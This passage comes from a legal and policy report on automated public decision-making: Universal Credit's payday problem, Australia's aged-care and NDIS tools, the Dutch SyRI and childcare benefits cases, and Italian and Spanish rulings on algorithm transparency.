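| Assessment period | Wages counted | Wages above the allowance | Deduction (63%) | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary month | £472 | £280 | £176 | £774 |
| 28 February to 30 March | £944 | £752 | £474 | £476 |
| 31 March to 29 April | £0 | £0 | £0 | £950 |

She would have received £1,547 in benefit over two ordinary months. Over the two periods around Easter she received £1,426, although she had done the same work for the same pay. The £121 difference is 63 per cent of one work allowance, which she could not use in a period without wages and could not carry over. This happened four times in 2018 because of the calendar, at a cost of about £484, close to the £500 a year she described to the court. The variation itself also harmed her, because the small award arrived a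 week after the period ended and pushed her into her overdraft.

Officials could set aside an employer's report only if it was inaccurate or late, and her employer's was neither. Another claimant, Claire Woods, closed her claim and opened a new one, but her old dates still applied because she had not been off the benefit for six months. Two others asked their employers to move their payday, and the employers refused.

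Four women sought judicial review. In *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal first considered what the regulation meant. A lower court had read it as allowing a payment to be moved into the month in which the person earned it. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because officials would then have had to work out which month every bonus, commission and lump sum belonged to, when Parliament had meant a computer to do the calculation for millions of people. Meers, in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, attributes the double counting to the design of the computer system. The judgment shows that this design is hard to separate from the regulation, because the regulation was drafted for a computer to apply.

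The claimants won because the court found the minister's continuing refusal to write an exception irrational, meaning outside the range of reasonable responses. Courts seldom accept this argument. Lady Justice Rose, who wrote the main judgment, weighed the harm of leaving the problem alone against the disadvantages of solving it. The government's barrister accepted that the effect was arbitrary and served no policy. It was predictable and might affect 85,000 claimants for as long as they stayed on the benefit. It also worked against the main purpose of Universal Credit, to make work pay. It led Woods to turn down a promotion and to put off a career in the health service, which pays its staff on the last working day of the month. She worked at a livestock auction and a café instead. The official papers did not show that ministers had ever considered the problem and decided to accept it.

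The department's main defence was the cost of changing the software. It had spent £1.3 billion on the system and expected to spend another £1 billion. One senior official said enabling the calculator to change assessment periods would require a complete rebuild, costing at least many hundreds of millions of pounds. Another estimated that the cheapest fix would cost about £7.35 million, not counting savings lost to delay. Correcting a claimant's award by hand would take an official an hour and a half, and the correction would last only until the claimant changed jobs.

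The court accepted that automation saved money and that simple rules always produce some hard cases, but it did not believe that a fix was unaffordable. The department had amended the regulations many times "without fatally upsetting the computer", and Rose thought that such a complex program could surely be modified to recognise a month-end payday and move the second payment into the next period. Correction by hand also seems to have been possible. By the department's own figures, 85,000 cases at an hour and a half each would take 127,500 hours, about a year's work for 80 officials.

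The judges left the choice of remedy to the department. New regulations that let officials move a monthly wage into a different assessment period took effect on 16 November 2020, less than five months after the judgment. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Explanatory Memorandum to the Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020) predicted no significant impact on the public sector. It does not give the cost of the software work, but that prediction is hard to reconcile with the warnings the court had heard.

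The new regulations did not cover past months. A hospital records assistant, who had received no Universal Credit in four assessment periods of 2020 because each contained two wage payments, appealed and lost because the first tribunal thought that the old regulations still governed those periods. In February 2023 the Upper Tribunal held in *JN v SSWP (UC)* (2023) that the department could not lawfully apply a calculation that the Court of Appeal had declared irrational, and cancelled all four decisions. The judge did not work out what the woman was owed. The old method was unlawful and the new one did not apply to those periods, so only the minister could decide how to calculate her award.

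Future claimants may find *Johnson* hard to rely on, because Lord Justice Underhill wrote that the case depended on its particular facts and did not affect the lawfulness of Universal Credit more generally.

### The British right to human intervention

Data protection law gives people in Britain a separate right to involve a human being. Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the European Union. Until 2026, Article 22 of that version generally banned significant decisions made solely by software, with exceptions that included decisions authorised by legislation. A person who received such a decision had a month to ask for reconsideration or for a new decision that was not fully automated.

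The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed the general prohibition on such decisions. As the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains, organisations may now automate them, subject to safeguards, unless special category data is involved. Tighter limits remain for this data, which covers sensitive information such as health records. An organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest the result and, as under the old rules, obtain human intervention. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6)* (2026) brought these provisions into effect on 5 February 2026, and the old rules still apply to decisions made before that date.

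Neither version would have helped Johnson much, because the official who intervened would have had to apply the same regulation to the same two pay packets. Data protection law can require a person to review a decision, but the law governing the benefit determines what that person may change.

### Australia's aged-care tool

Australia introduced Support at Home, which pays for older people's care in their own homes, in November 2025. An assessor enters the person's answers about their health, mobility and circumstances in the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then sets the person's priority and assigns one of eight funding levels. When journalists called the algorithm AI, the health department replied that it was a "classification algorithm". The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question* reports that the algorithm follows rules set out in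 section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, so the method has an explicit legal basis, unlike Robodebt's averaging.

In practice, the same legal basis also prevents officials from departing from the algorithm's answer. An official formally decides each person's level but must use the criteria, methods or procedures in the rules, according to internal notes that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports evidence to a Senate inquiry that the government decided to remove assessors' power of override in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget. At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the point of the assessors was.

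Reports in 2026 said that people who review these assessments can only order another run of the tool. For aged care this seems largely right. The same rules presumably bind reviewers, who can correct a wrongly recorded answer and rerun the algorithm but cannot accept the answers and choose a higher level. The department's interim remedy has the same limit. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* describes a new function that lets assessors reopen and amend an assessment but not overrule its result. An assessor who is convinced that a person needs more help therefore has an incentive to adjust the answers until the level rises, since there is no other way to provide it, and that would make the record unreliable for any later review.

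Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that requests for review have risen nearly sixfold. The system rated John Wilson, a 91-year-old, a low priority, and he died before receiving any funding (SBS News, *'Never seen anything so complicated'*). The Inspector-General of Aged Care (2026) told the Senate inquiry that flaws in the tool, together with long waits and higher charges, were too often speeding up older people's decline.

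The government has given way slowly. In June 2026 the opposition was promoting a bill to restore the override. The government then announced its own change to the law, which would allow human intervention when a priority or funding level is "clearly incorrect", according to the industry body Ageing Australia. On 26 October the Commonwealth Ombudsman published a finding that the department had administered the tool unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) adds that the government expected a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. The Ombudsman's office did much better than in 2017, when it cleared Robodebt's rules, but its findings do not change the law. Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, reports that a Senate committee was still calling for immediate legislation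 in late November, a year after officials lost the power to override the algorithm.

### Automating discretion in disability insurance

While aged-care assessors were asking for their override back, the government was preparing to automate more decisions in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for about 774,000 people with permanent and significant disabilities. The scheme's costs rose by 11.3 per cent in the year to March 2026, against a government target of 8 per cent. In May the government introduced a bill that aimed mainly to slow that growth but also contained two sections on automation.

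The Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) explains that these sections let the head of the agency that runs the scheme use a computer program to pay or reject claims, approve plans under the older planning system and take other administrative actions. The minister can extend the list without a new Act. The candidates the government named are the checks on applicants' age and residence, and decisions under a new planning system that starts in April 2027.

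Edward Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, and Sarah Sacher, both of the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), pointed out in a UTS article (2026) that the bill expressly allowed the automation of decisions involving "discretion" and "evaluative" judgement. In principle, a program could therefore decide how much support a disabled person needs, a question that has no single right answer and requires someone to weigh different considerations.

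The government argued that automation suits low-value, routine claims with clearly defined criteria. It also defended the minister's power to extend the list as cautious, because it would authorise automation for further provisions only once it had shown that they were suitable. The case for automating routine claims is strong, given the size of the scheme, and the critics largely accepted it. But this is not a reason for the bill to cover discretionary decisions. The government could have limited automation to claims with fixed criteria and returned to Parliament to extend it.

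Santow and Sacher also objected to the safeguards. The bill required guidance on automated decisions but did not say what it should contain. For these decisions, the bill replaced the usual internal review by a more senior officer with a power for the head of the agency to intervene when they saw fit. Santow and Sacher wrote that officials use such a power in immigration cases only in highly exceptional circumstances. Georgia van Toorn, an academic quoted by the Parliamentary Library, wanted the whole system open to scrutiny, including the classification rules and the training data.

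Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026, and the automation sections were due to start seven days after royal assent. Some late amendments seem to respond to Robodebt. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), the agency must now tell people if it believes they owe a debt and why, and give participants 28 days to respond. If it does not answer a request to reassess a person's plan within 90 days, the law treats the request as refused and the person can seek a review. Officials can therefore no longer block an appeal by declining to make a decision, as they had with Robodebt debts.

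The same list of Senate amendments contains nothing about automated decisions. But *NDIS Bill 2026 passes into law* (2026), by Plan Partners, a company that manages participants' funds, mentions an amendment that lets participants have a person review such decisions. That amendment may belong to an earlier round of changes, and the company does not say what the reviewer may do. Pocock argued that the automation provisions remained unacceptable, according to abilityNEWS's *The end of the NDIS*.

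The reports that reviewers can only rerun the tool are therefore harder to confirm for disability insurance than for aged care. If the rules for the new plans fix a person's budget as tightly as the aged-care rules fix a funding level, a human reviewer will be in the same position as the aged-care assessors.

### What an override has to allow

There are reasonable arguments against allowing any override. The federal officials who supervised Arkansas wanted two people with the same needs to receive the same hours of care, whichever nurse visited them, and they rejected professional discretion as subjective. Overrides may also favour people who complain loudly or have relatives to complain for them. But fixed tiers create unfairness too, because two people can give the same answers on a form and need quite different amounts of help. An agency that requires written reasons for each override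 can check whether its staff are consistent, and can find faults in the rule by looking for repeated overrides for the same condition.

The standard for using the power matters as much as its existence. In a merits review, the reviewer normally decides what the right decision is. "Clearly incorrect" is a harder test, and a person whose funding level is one step too low may well fail it. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports that Kate Chaney, the independent member behind the 2026 bill on automated decisions, told Parliament that the aged-care change was "damage control". Whoever hears the appeal also needs the power. If only the front-line assessor has it, the person must still persuade the official who made the original assessment.

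An override works best when a problem is particular to one person, as with an unusual disability in Arkansas. When tens of thousands of people share a problem, correcting cases one at a time is slow and misses everyone who does not ask, so it is better to change the rule, as the British department eventually did. Germany and South Korea allow full automation only where officials have no discretion. That limit would rule out the most contentious uses in the Australian disability scheme, but it would not have helped Johnson, whose award involved no discretion at any stage.

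## The Netherlands: the SyRI judgment and the childcare benefits affair

In Australia, Arkansas and Britain, people had a result to dispute, such as a debt or a number of care hours. The Dutch system SyRI instead gave officials the names of people to investigate, and nobody had to tell those people. Associations challenged SyRI in court and won in 2020. Before then, Dutch parents had been fighting demands to repay their childcare benefits. They received decision letters and could appeal as far as the highest administrative court, but judges upheld the demands until 2019.

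### How SyRI produced a risk report

SyRI is short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication". Parliament gave it a legal basis in 2014, after Dutch agencies had spent about ten years comparing one another's records to find fraud. In the Waterproof project, which began in 2005, officials used water companies' consumption figures to check the living arrangements of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities.

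*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (The Hague District Court, 2020) describes the later procedure for using SyRI. Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality, the tax administration and the labour inspectorate, formed an alliance for a project and applied to the Minister of Social Affairs. Their application had to state which data they would supply and which risk model they wanted to use. The rules allowed 17 categories of data, including data on people's work, taxes, debts, housing, education, pensions and benefits.

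A government-appointed foundation then merged the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes. Its software compared the records with a list of risk indicators. The government gave a few examples, including two benefit claimants who registered at different addresses but lived together, and a person who had several lock-up garages and registered several vehicles within a short time. Each indicator carried points, and less likely indicators carried more. If the total reached a fixed threshold, the software marked a possible hit.

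The foundation decoded the hits and passed them to analysts at the inspectorate, who looked for errors and decided which people were worth investigating. The minister then sent the alliance a risk report on each of them. Police and prosecutors could ask for the reports too, and the minister could keep them in a register for two years.

Officials launched five projects after the legislation took effect, and the government confirmed in court that they had used SyRI only in what they called problem districts. In Rotterdam the system picked out 1,263 addresses, according to The Correspondent's *An algorithm was taken to court and it lost*. Privacy First, a foundation among the claimants, says the mayor of Rotterdam stopped the city's project in 2019 over doubts about its legal basis. It adds that in June of that year the newspaper de Volkskrant reported that SyRI had not caught a single fraudster.

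### Why those reported could hardly sue

The minister had to announce each project in the Government Gazette, which few residents read. Municipalities could send residents a letter but did not have to. Nobody had to tell people that SyRI had processed their data, or that the minister had issued a risk report on them. They could ask to see their entry in the register, but they would first have had to suspect it existed.

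A person who learned that SyRI had flagged them would have had little to appeal against. Dutch administrative courts hear appeals against official decisions, and the government stressed that a risk report had no automatic legal consequences. If an investigator later cut the person's benefit, the appeal would concern whether they had broken the rules, and probably not why the software had picked them. Human Rights Watch (2020) added that people could hardly challenge the decision to investigate them without knowing how the model calculated risk.

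Two writers, including the columnist Maxim Februari, joined the case as individuals. The court refused to hear their claims because they had offered no facts suggesting a concrete link between their own lives and the data in SyRI. It was not enough that the legislation could in principle reach almost anyone. But the government kept secret which data it had used in each project, so hardly anyone could have supplied such facts.

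### How associations got into court

Under section 305a of Book 3 of the Dutch Civil Code, an association or foundation may sue to protect other people's interests, even without a victim, if its articles give it that purpose. The court admitted four organisations on this basis: the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists (NJCM), the Civil Rights Protection Platform, Privacy First and a body representing independent psychotherapists and their patients. It turned away the National Clients' Council, which speaks for benefit recipients, because it had no legal personality. The trade union federation FNV took part in support but made no claims of its own.

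The organisations sued in the civil courts, which hear claims that legislation itself is unlawful. Their position was much stronger than that of the Australians who challenged Robodebt. The Australian government could try to end a case by cancelling the claimant's debt. The Dutch organisations had no debt at stake, so the State would have had to abandon SyRI to end their case.

Dutch courts may not test an Act of Parliament against the constitution, but they must set aside one that conflicts with a binding treaty provision. The claimants therefore relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, home and correspondence.

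### Private life and the fair balance

Under Article 8, a state may interfere with private life only if the interference is in accordance with the law, serves a listed purpose such as the country's economic well-being, and is "necessary in a democratic society". Necessity requires a pressing social need, means proportionate to the aim, and no less intrusive way of achieving it.

Both sides accepted that SyRI interfered with private life, but they disagreed about how seriously because they described the system differently. The claimants described it as an untargeted dragnet that used data mining and deep learning, a form of machine learning. The State said that it compared existing records using "a simple decision tree". The court could not tell which description was right because the State had withheld the risk model and its indicators, arguing that people would otherwise adjust their behaviour.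 The court accepted for the time being that SyRI did not use deep learning, but noted that the legislation would have allowed it. It also held that a risk report had a significant effect on a person's private life, even if no investigation followed.

The court then skipped the condition that the interference be in accordance with the law, because it found that SyRI would fail the necessity test anyway. Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken (2021), in *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*, doubt that this was justified. A finding that the rules were too vague for people to foresee their effects would have been a more basic objection to secrecy. Rachovitsa and Johann, in *The Human Rights Implications of the Use of AI*, think digital welfare schemes are likely to fail on this point.

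The court sided with the government on the need for SyRI. It accepted that fraud was costly and that there was a pressing social need to combat it, citing undisputed estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. The claimants argued that the projects had produced no results, but the judges replied that the State did not have to prove in advance that the instrument worked.

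The remaining question was whether the SyRI legislation struck a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life. The court held that a state applying new technology has a special responsibility to strike that balance, an idea it took from a European Court of Human Rights judgment on the British police's storage of DNA. It then read three principles of EU data protection law into Article 8.

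The court's main concern was transparency. The legislation did not show which facts could justify a finding of increased risk, what kind of algorithm the model used, or how the inspectorate had tested it. The court did not see how people could defend themselves against a report based on such a model. It also could not check the model for discrimination, and it saw a risk that SyRI would make links based on bias, for instance against people with low incomes or an immigrant background. The analysts' review did not remove that risk, because their selection method was also secret.

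**Purpose limitation** means that an authority may use data only for the specific purpose for which it collected them. The court found the stated aim specific enough on its own, but it objected to the use of so much data with no independent check beforehand that a project needed them.

Data minimisation means using no more data than necessary. The judges found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data that is not eligible" for SyRI. Each agency assessed only whether its own files were necessary, and nobody assessed whether combining them was necessary. A national steering group advised the minister on each project, but its advice was not binding and its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud. The State had not carried out a privacy impact assessment for each project, although there had been only five.

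Together, these defects meant that the legislation did not strike a fair balance. The State had also cited earlier Dutch rulings that allowed agencies to link files to select people for checks. The court distinguished those rulings because they concerned limited sets of data and profiles based on objective criteria. It also said that risk profiles do not in themselves breach Article 8.

### What the court ordered and what it left open

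The court declared that the provisions on SyRI were not binding on the four organisations or on the people whose interests they represent. Those people include all Dutch citizens, whom Privacy First represents. The State paid €3,250.51 in costs and, according to Privacy First, did not appeal, so the judgment became final.

The judges rejected most of the other claims. They left in force the separate provision that lets agencies pool data to fight fraud. They would not order the State to disclose the models from two projects, because the claimants could seek them through the administrative courts. After two years of litigation, the claimants still did not know how SyRI worked. The judges also declined to order the destruction of all the data the projects had collected.

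Because the government would not disclose the SyRI model, the court treated its claim that the model was sound as unproven. The court did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone, that its results were inaccurate, or that it used machine learning, and it could not have done so without seeing the model. The judgment is a useful precedent for people who face an opaque system, since they would otherwise have to prove a fault in something they cannot examine.

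The court also declined to decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The claimants said it was, because deleting false hits was not meaningful human involvement. The State disagreed and argued that the exceptions would apply in any case. The answer is still uncertain. The 2023 SCHUFA ruling on credit scores helps the claimants' argument, but SyRI's analysts reviewed the hits before anyone received a report, and the outcome would depend on how often they disagreed with the software. The court also left open whether SyRI violated the Convention rights to a fair hearing and an effective remedy, which bear most directly on what a person on the list could do.

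### Childcare benefits: appeals that failed

Parents in the childcare benefits affair knew that decisions had been made about them. Working parents receive an allowance that covers part of the cost of childcare. The benefits office, then a branch of the tax administration, paid it in monthly advances and settled the final amount afterwards. Parents had to pay the rest of the cost themselves and be able to prove that they had done so.

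If a parent could not prove having paid the full personal share, or if the paperwork was incomplete, the office often decided that the parent had been entitled to nothing. It then reclaimed the allowance for the whole year. Suppose that childcare cost €10,000, that the allowance covered 80 per cent of it, and that the parent could prove payment of only €9,500. A proportionate settlement would be:

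- Allowance received: €10,000 × 0.8 = €8,000
- Allowance due: €9,500 × 0.8 = €7,600
- Amount to repay: €400

Under the office's approach, the parent owed €8,000. Some parents had to repay several years of benefits at once, amounting to tens of thousands of euros. Officials also classed many of them as having acted intentionally or with gross negligence, and therefore refused them a manageable repayment plan.

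Parents could object to the office, then appeal to a district court and finally to the Council of State, the highest court for these cases. For years the Council of State upheld the all-or-nothing approach. It held that a parent who could not prove all the costs had no entitlement at all. The general Act on income-related benefits said that a person owed the amount of a recovery in its entirety, and the judges took this to mean that neither the office nor a court could reduce it for hardship. Entitlement and recovery became bound decisions, with no room to consider whether the result was reasonable. A parent could therefore lose even after a full hearing before an independent judge, because the judge read the law the same way as the office.

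The Council of State abandoned both readings on 23 October 2019. The office then had to take account of the costs a parent had demonstrably paid, and to weigh the consequences before deciding how much to reclaim. Parliament had not changed the relevant wording, so if it allowed a milder reading in 2019, it had allowed one earlier. In the court's defence, politicians had wanted a strict law, especially after a 2013 scandal over organised benefit fraud, but the Council of State acknowledged in 2021 that it had kept to the strict line for too long.

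The government had also received an internal warning in March 2017, when Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the benefits office, wrote a memo advising that the office had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors disregarded the memo, much as Australian officials did with early legal advice on Robodebt. Palmen later became the state secretary in charge of compensating the victims.

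### Risk selection and nationality

Software mainly helped officials choose whom to check and, unlike in Robodebt, did not calculate these debts. From 2013 the benefits office used a risk model that learned from past cases and scored applications. Officials manually reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but could not see why the model had rated a person as risky. Separately, anti-fraud teams investigated entire childminding agencies and treated their customers as suspects.

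One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million. A court hearing a parent's appeal was unlikely to discover that nationality had played a role. It examined the parent's contracts and receipts, and an incomplete file looked the same whether an official had picked it at random or a model had picked it because the mother was not Dutch. Under the all-or-nothing rule, being selected put almost any parent at risk, since a thorough check can turn up a gap in almost anyone's paperwork.

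A persistent lawyer, journalists and a few members of parliament uncovered the pattern by comparing many cases. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the office, ministers, legislators and judges had failed the parents, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

### Compensation

By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied to the recovery scheme and officials had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the finance ministry's progress report (Ministerie van Financiën, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*, 2026). Compensation includes an extra 25 per cent of the sum a parent lost and €500 for each half-year the problems lasted, with a minimum of €30,000. A parent who lost €8,000 and had ten years of trouble would get back the €8,000 plus €2,000 and €10,000, a total of €20,000, which the scheme raises to €30,000. About 61 per cent of recognised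 parents received no more than the minimum, and the average was €40,418. By then the government had paid more than €1.7 billion in these awards, according to answers by the state secretary on berthub.eu.

The flat minimum was meant to get money to people quickly, but it also attracted weak claims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) describes an investigation by the newspaper NRC, in which seven people closely involved in the assessments said that officials had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. That would be nearly half of the total and would have cost at least €600 million. Internal warnings went unheeded, and help for the real victims took longer as a result. The ministry is not reclaiming the money.

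The scheme has also produced many disputes of its own. By the end of 2025 people had lodged 19,903 objections to its decisions, and officials had dealt with 11,200 of them. Nearly half of those ended without a ruling, often because the parent and the office settled. Where officials did rule, 37 per cent of the objections succeeded wholly or partly. After a full assessment, officials also recognised about 14,740 parents whom they had not recognised at the first, quick check.

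Parents whose losses exceed the standard amounts can claim further damages, but settling these claims is slow. In September 2026, one of the two main routes, run by a foundation, was settling about 300 claims a month and needed to settle at least 675 a month to meet the government's target for the end of 2027 (Hart van Nederland, *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, 2026). In October the government proposed a bill to set out the steps and deadlines more clearly (Enneking, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*, 2026).

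Some of the harm cannot be calculated by a formula. Authorities took children into care from some of the affected families. The government had promised to re-examine all those cases, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that it was not, for now, doing so for all of them. Children have begun to sue on their own behalf. In a ruling published on 25 November, the Hague court held the State liable for harm to the children of an affected parent, and three members of parliament questioned the government about it on 3 December (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026). The ruling came seven years after the Council of State had changed its reading of the law.

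### Data sharing and risk profiling after SyRI

No single system has replaced SyRI. Soon after the judgment, the government proposed a broader data-sharing law, which opponents called "Super SyRI" and Appelman and colleagues judged arguably more invasive than SyRI. Parliament passed a revised version, the Data Processing by Partnerships Act, in June 2024. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024), the act took effect on 1 March 2025 and covers four existing partnerships that deal with organised crime, money laundering, criminal assets, and care and safety problems. Welfare fraud is therefore not its main target, though the partnerships may come across it.

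The government says the Act sets strict conditions for processing. According to Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, the FNV and the National Clients' Council fear that it will lead to new benefits affairs, and the data protection authority opposed several drafts. The government can add further partnerships, but a second Act, *Wet van 26 juni 2024* (Staatsblad, 2024), guarantees Parliament a say in that decision.

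The rules on algorithms themselves are more limited. The Dutch statute that accompanies the GDPR, as passed in 2018, lets authorities make fully automated decisions where their legal duties require it, but not on the basis of profiling. Parliament amended the statute in June 2026 to streamline and update data protection law, and a decree the following month, Staatsblad's *Besluit van 9 juli 2026* (2026), set the date the changes take effect. EU law adds rights to an explanation of some decisions. None of these rules requires an authority to tell people that a score has selected them for a check, which was the central problem with SyRI. Officials might check a large number of people, since more than 6 million households rely on the benefits office, which will pay out about €22 billion in 2026, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026).

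Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, conclude that the judgment had limited immediate effects because it was tied to the circumstances of the case. Appelman and colleagues go further, arguing that the court treated secrecy as a defect the government could cure with enough safeguards, and never asked whether it is justified at all to suspect people of fraud in this way. The judgment's wording supports them, since the court objected to the lack of insight into the model "or at least" to the lack of safeguards that would compensate for it. A new law could therefore presumably keep a model secret if an independent body inspected it.

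This criticism is right about the result but a little hard on the judges. They had to decide on a system they had not seen, and a ban on all risk profiling would have gone far beyond the evidence. It would also have ruled out sensible uses, since an agency that cannot check everyone will catch more fraud with good selection criteria than with random checks. Whether the criteria are good is an empirical question, and the SyRI judgment is weak as a precedent because the court did not specify how well a model must perform, or how unequal its effects may be, to comply with Article 8.

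In 2012, DUO, the Dutch agency that administers student grants, began scoring students on their type of education, their age and the distance to their parents' home to choose whom to check for falsely claiming to live away from home. Origin was not among these criteria, but journalists reported in 2023 that nearly all the students in the disputes known to lawyers had a migration background. The scoring continued for more than three years after the SyRI judgment. The government apologised in 2024 and set aside €61 million to repay the students.

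## Italy and Spain: seeing the rules inside the program

The organisations that stopped SyRI won without seeing its risk model, but they were challenging the legislation as a whole. A person who disputes a single result usually has to show what went wrong in their own case, which can be impossible without knowing what the program did.

To show that a refusal is unlawful, a person compares the law's conditions with how the authority applied them. A clerk's letter often reveals the mistake by naming the condition the clerk thought the person had failed. A program may leave out a condition, test only one of several, or treat a missing record as a "no", but the person gets the same short refusal each time. Courts in Italy and Spain have had to decide how much of the program people may see when they challenge a refusal.

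### Teachers sent across Italy

In 2015 Italy began an extraordinary plan to hire teachers on permanent contracts. Applicants, who already had places in a points-based ranking, listed the country's provinces in order of preference and said whether they preferred ordinary posts or posts supporting disabled pupils. The law required the ministry to search each applicant's provinces in that order for the preferred type of post. A program did the matching in phases. Phase B filled existing vacancies, and phase C, a few weeks later, filled extra posts that the law had created to broaden teaching and cover short absences.

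According to the Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza n. 2270* (2019), a judgment of Italy's highest administrative court, a group of upper-secondary teachers had asked to stay in upper-secondary schools. In phase B they were instead offered posts in lower-secondary schools, in subjects they had never taught and in provinces far from home. In phase C, teachers with fewer points got the subjects and home provinces that the higher-ranked teachers had wanted.

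The order of the phases may explain some of this. A highly ranked teacher whom the program placed in a distant vacancy in phase B was no longer in the ranking when posts near home opened in phase C. If that is what happened, the program may have worked as the ministry intended, and the teachers' best argument would have been that the law did not allow this order. But the teachers could not tell whether it had happened, because their appointments came without reasons. They also complained that no official had looked at their individual situations.

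A lower administrative court rejected the teachers' claim in December 2016. On appeal, the Consiglio di Stato issued an interim order in August 2017 telling the ministry to look again for suitable local posts, regardless of the program's results. The ministry did so, and by the 2018–19 school year the teachers had acceptable posts in upper-secondary schools, before the court gave its final judgment on the program in April 2019.

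### Why the court treated the program as a rule

The court held that the technical rule inside an algorithm is a general administrative rule, which people write and the machine only applies. Writing the rule in mathematical form does not change its legal force. The court could instead have treated the program as office equipment and looked only at its results.

The rule must therefore meet the standards that apply to other administrative rules, such as publicity, reasonableness and proportionality. The court added that software has no discretion, so its designers must settle every possible case in advance, even improbable ones. This means that when the program is designed, the authority must use any discretion the law gives it. It must also keep testing and updating the program.

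A judge can then review the rule in full. The court said the judge should check the process, including how the authority built the program, what data it entered, and whether those data were valid, and should also check whether the rule itself is logical and reasonable. This is still judicial review, since the judge does not choose the best post for each teacher. But it covers cases like the double pay packets under Universal Credit, where the rule itself was at fault.

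None of this is possible if nobody outside the ministry can find out the rule, so the court required algorithms to be "knowable". That covers who wrote the algorithm, how they developed it, how it reaches a decision, what priorities it follows and which data it treats as relevant. The formula must also come with an explanation that turns it into a legal rule citizens and judges can read. The ministry had provided none of this. The court held that it was impossible to understand how the program had allocated the posts, and that this was enough to invalidate the procedure. It also found the results illogical and apparently contrary to the law on preferences.

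### Three principles for public algorithms

*Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), issued eight months later by the same section of the Consiglio di Stato, concerned a national transfer round held in 2016. The program had moved teachers to more distant provinces even though the ones they requested had vacancies. A lower court had ruled for the teachers on the broad ground that an algorithm had replaced any real administrative activity. The ministry appealed, arguing that the algorithm simply translated the ministry's directives into mathematics.

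The Consiglio di Stato dismissed the appeal but did not share the lower court's hostility to automation. It repeated that authorities should be encouraged to use software to process large numbers of applications under objective criteria. It saw no reason in principle to limit automation to bound (non-discretionary) decisions, although in April it had said that an authority could not leave discretion to software. It drew three principles from European law, mainly the GDPR.

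Under the principle of knowability, people have a right to know that an automated process concerns them and to receive meaningful, comprehensible information about its logic. The principle of non-exclusivity requires a human in the process who can check the program's result and confirm or reject it. Under the principle of non-discrimination, the authority must correct inaccurate data and prevent discriminatory effects, such as those based on ethnic origin, health or political opinion, even when the algorithm is fully understandable.

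The teachers won because the ministry had not made it possible to know how the program worked. The ministry had assumed that whatever the program did was lawful, but the court said that an authority must always prove this and explain it in technical terms, at least by setting out the program's instructions and how it worked. In April the teachers had shown specific breaches of the law, but in December the lack of transparency was enough for them to win. The authority's secrecy also counted against it in the SyRI case, but here the claimants were disputing their own results.

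The court also rejected the argument that software companies need confidentiality. It reasoned that a company supplying tools for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency that such power requires.

The principle of non-exclusivity is harder to apply. The court did not say what an official must do in each case, and it praised procedures in which the software leads directly to the final decision. In a national transfer round, an official can hardly re-examine every result. If a general power to correct errors on request satisfies the principle, the principle's effect depends on people knowing enough to make the request.

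Neither ruling gave the teachers the source code, the text that programmers write and the computer executes. The administrative court in Rome had gone further in March 2017 by ordering the ministry to give a teachers' union the code of the transfer program. *Artificial Intelligence, Administrative Powers and Safeguards* (della Cananea, 2026) uses an invented teacher called Caio to show that such disputes involve three separate claims. Caio asks for the source code, complains that the authority never published the program's criteria, and argues that a person should have checked the result. A court can accept any one of these claims without the others.

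### BOSCO and the electricity discount

The Spanish dispute was about the source code of BOSCO, a program belonging to the ministry responsible for energy. Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills, and in late 2018 all existing recipients had to reapply under stricter rules. The energy company uses BOSCO to check whether an applicant qualifies. The program draws on sensitive records, including tax and social security data.

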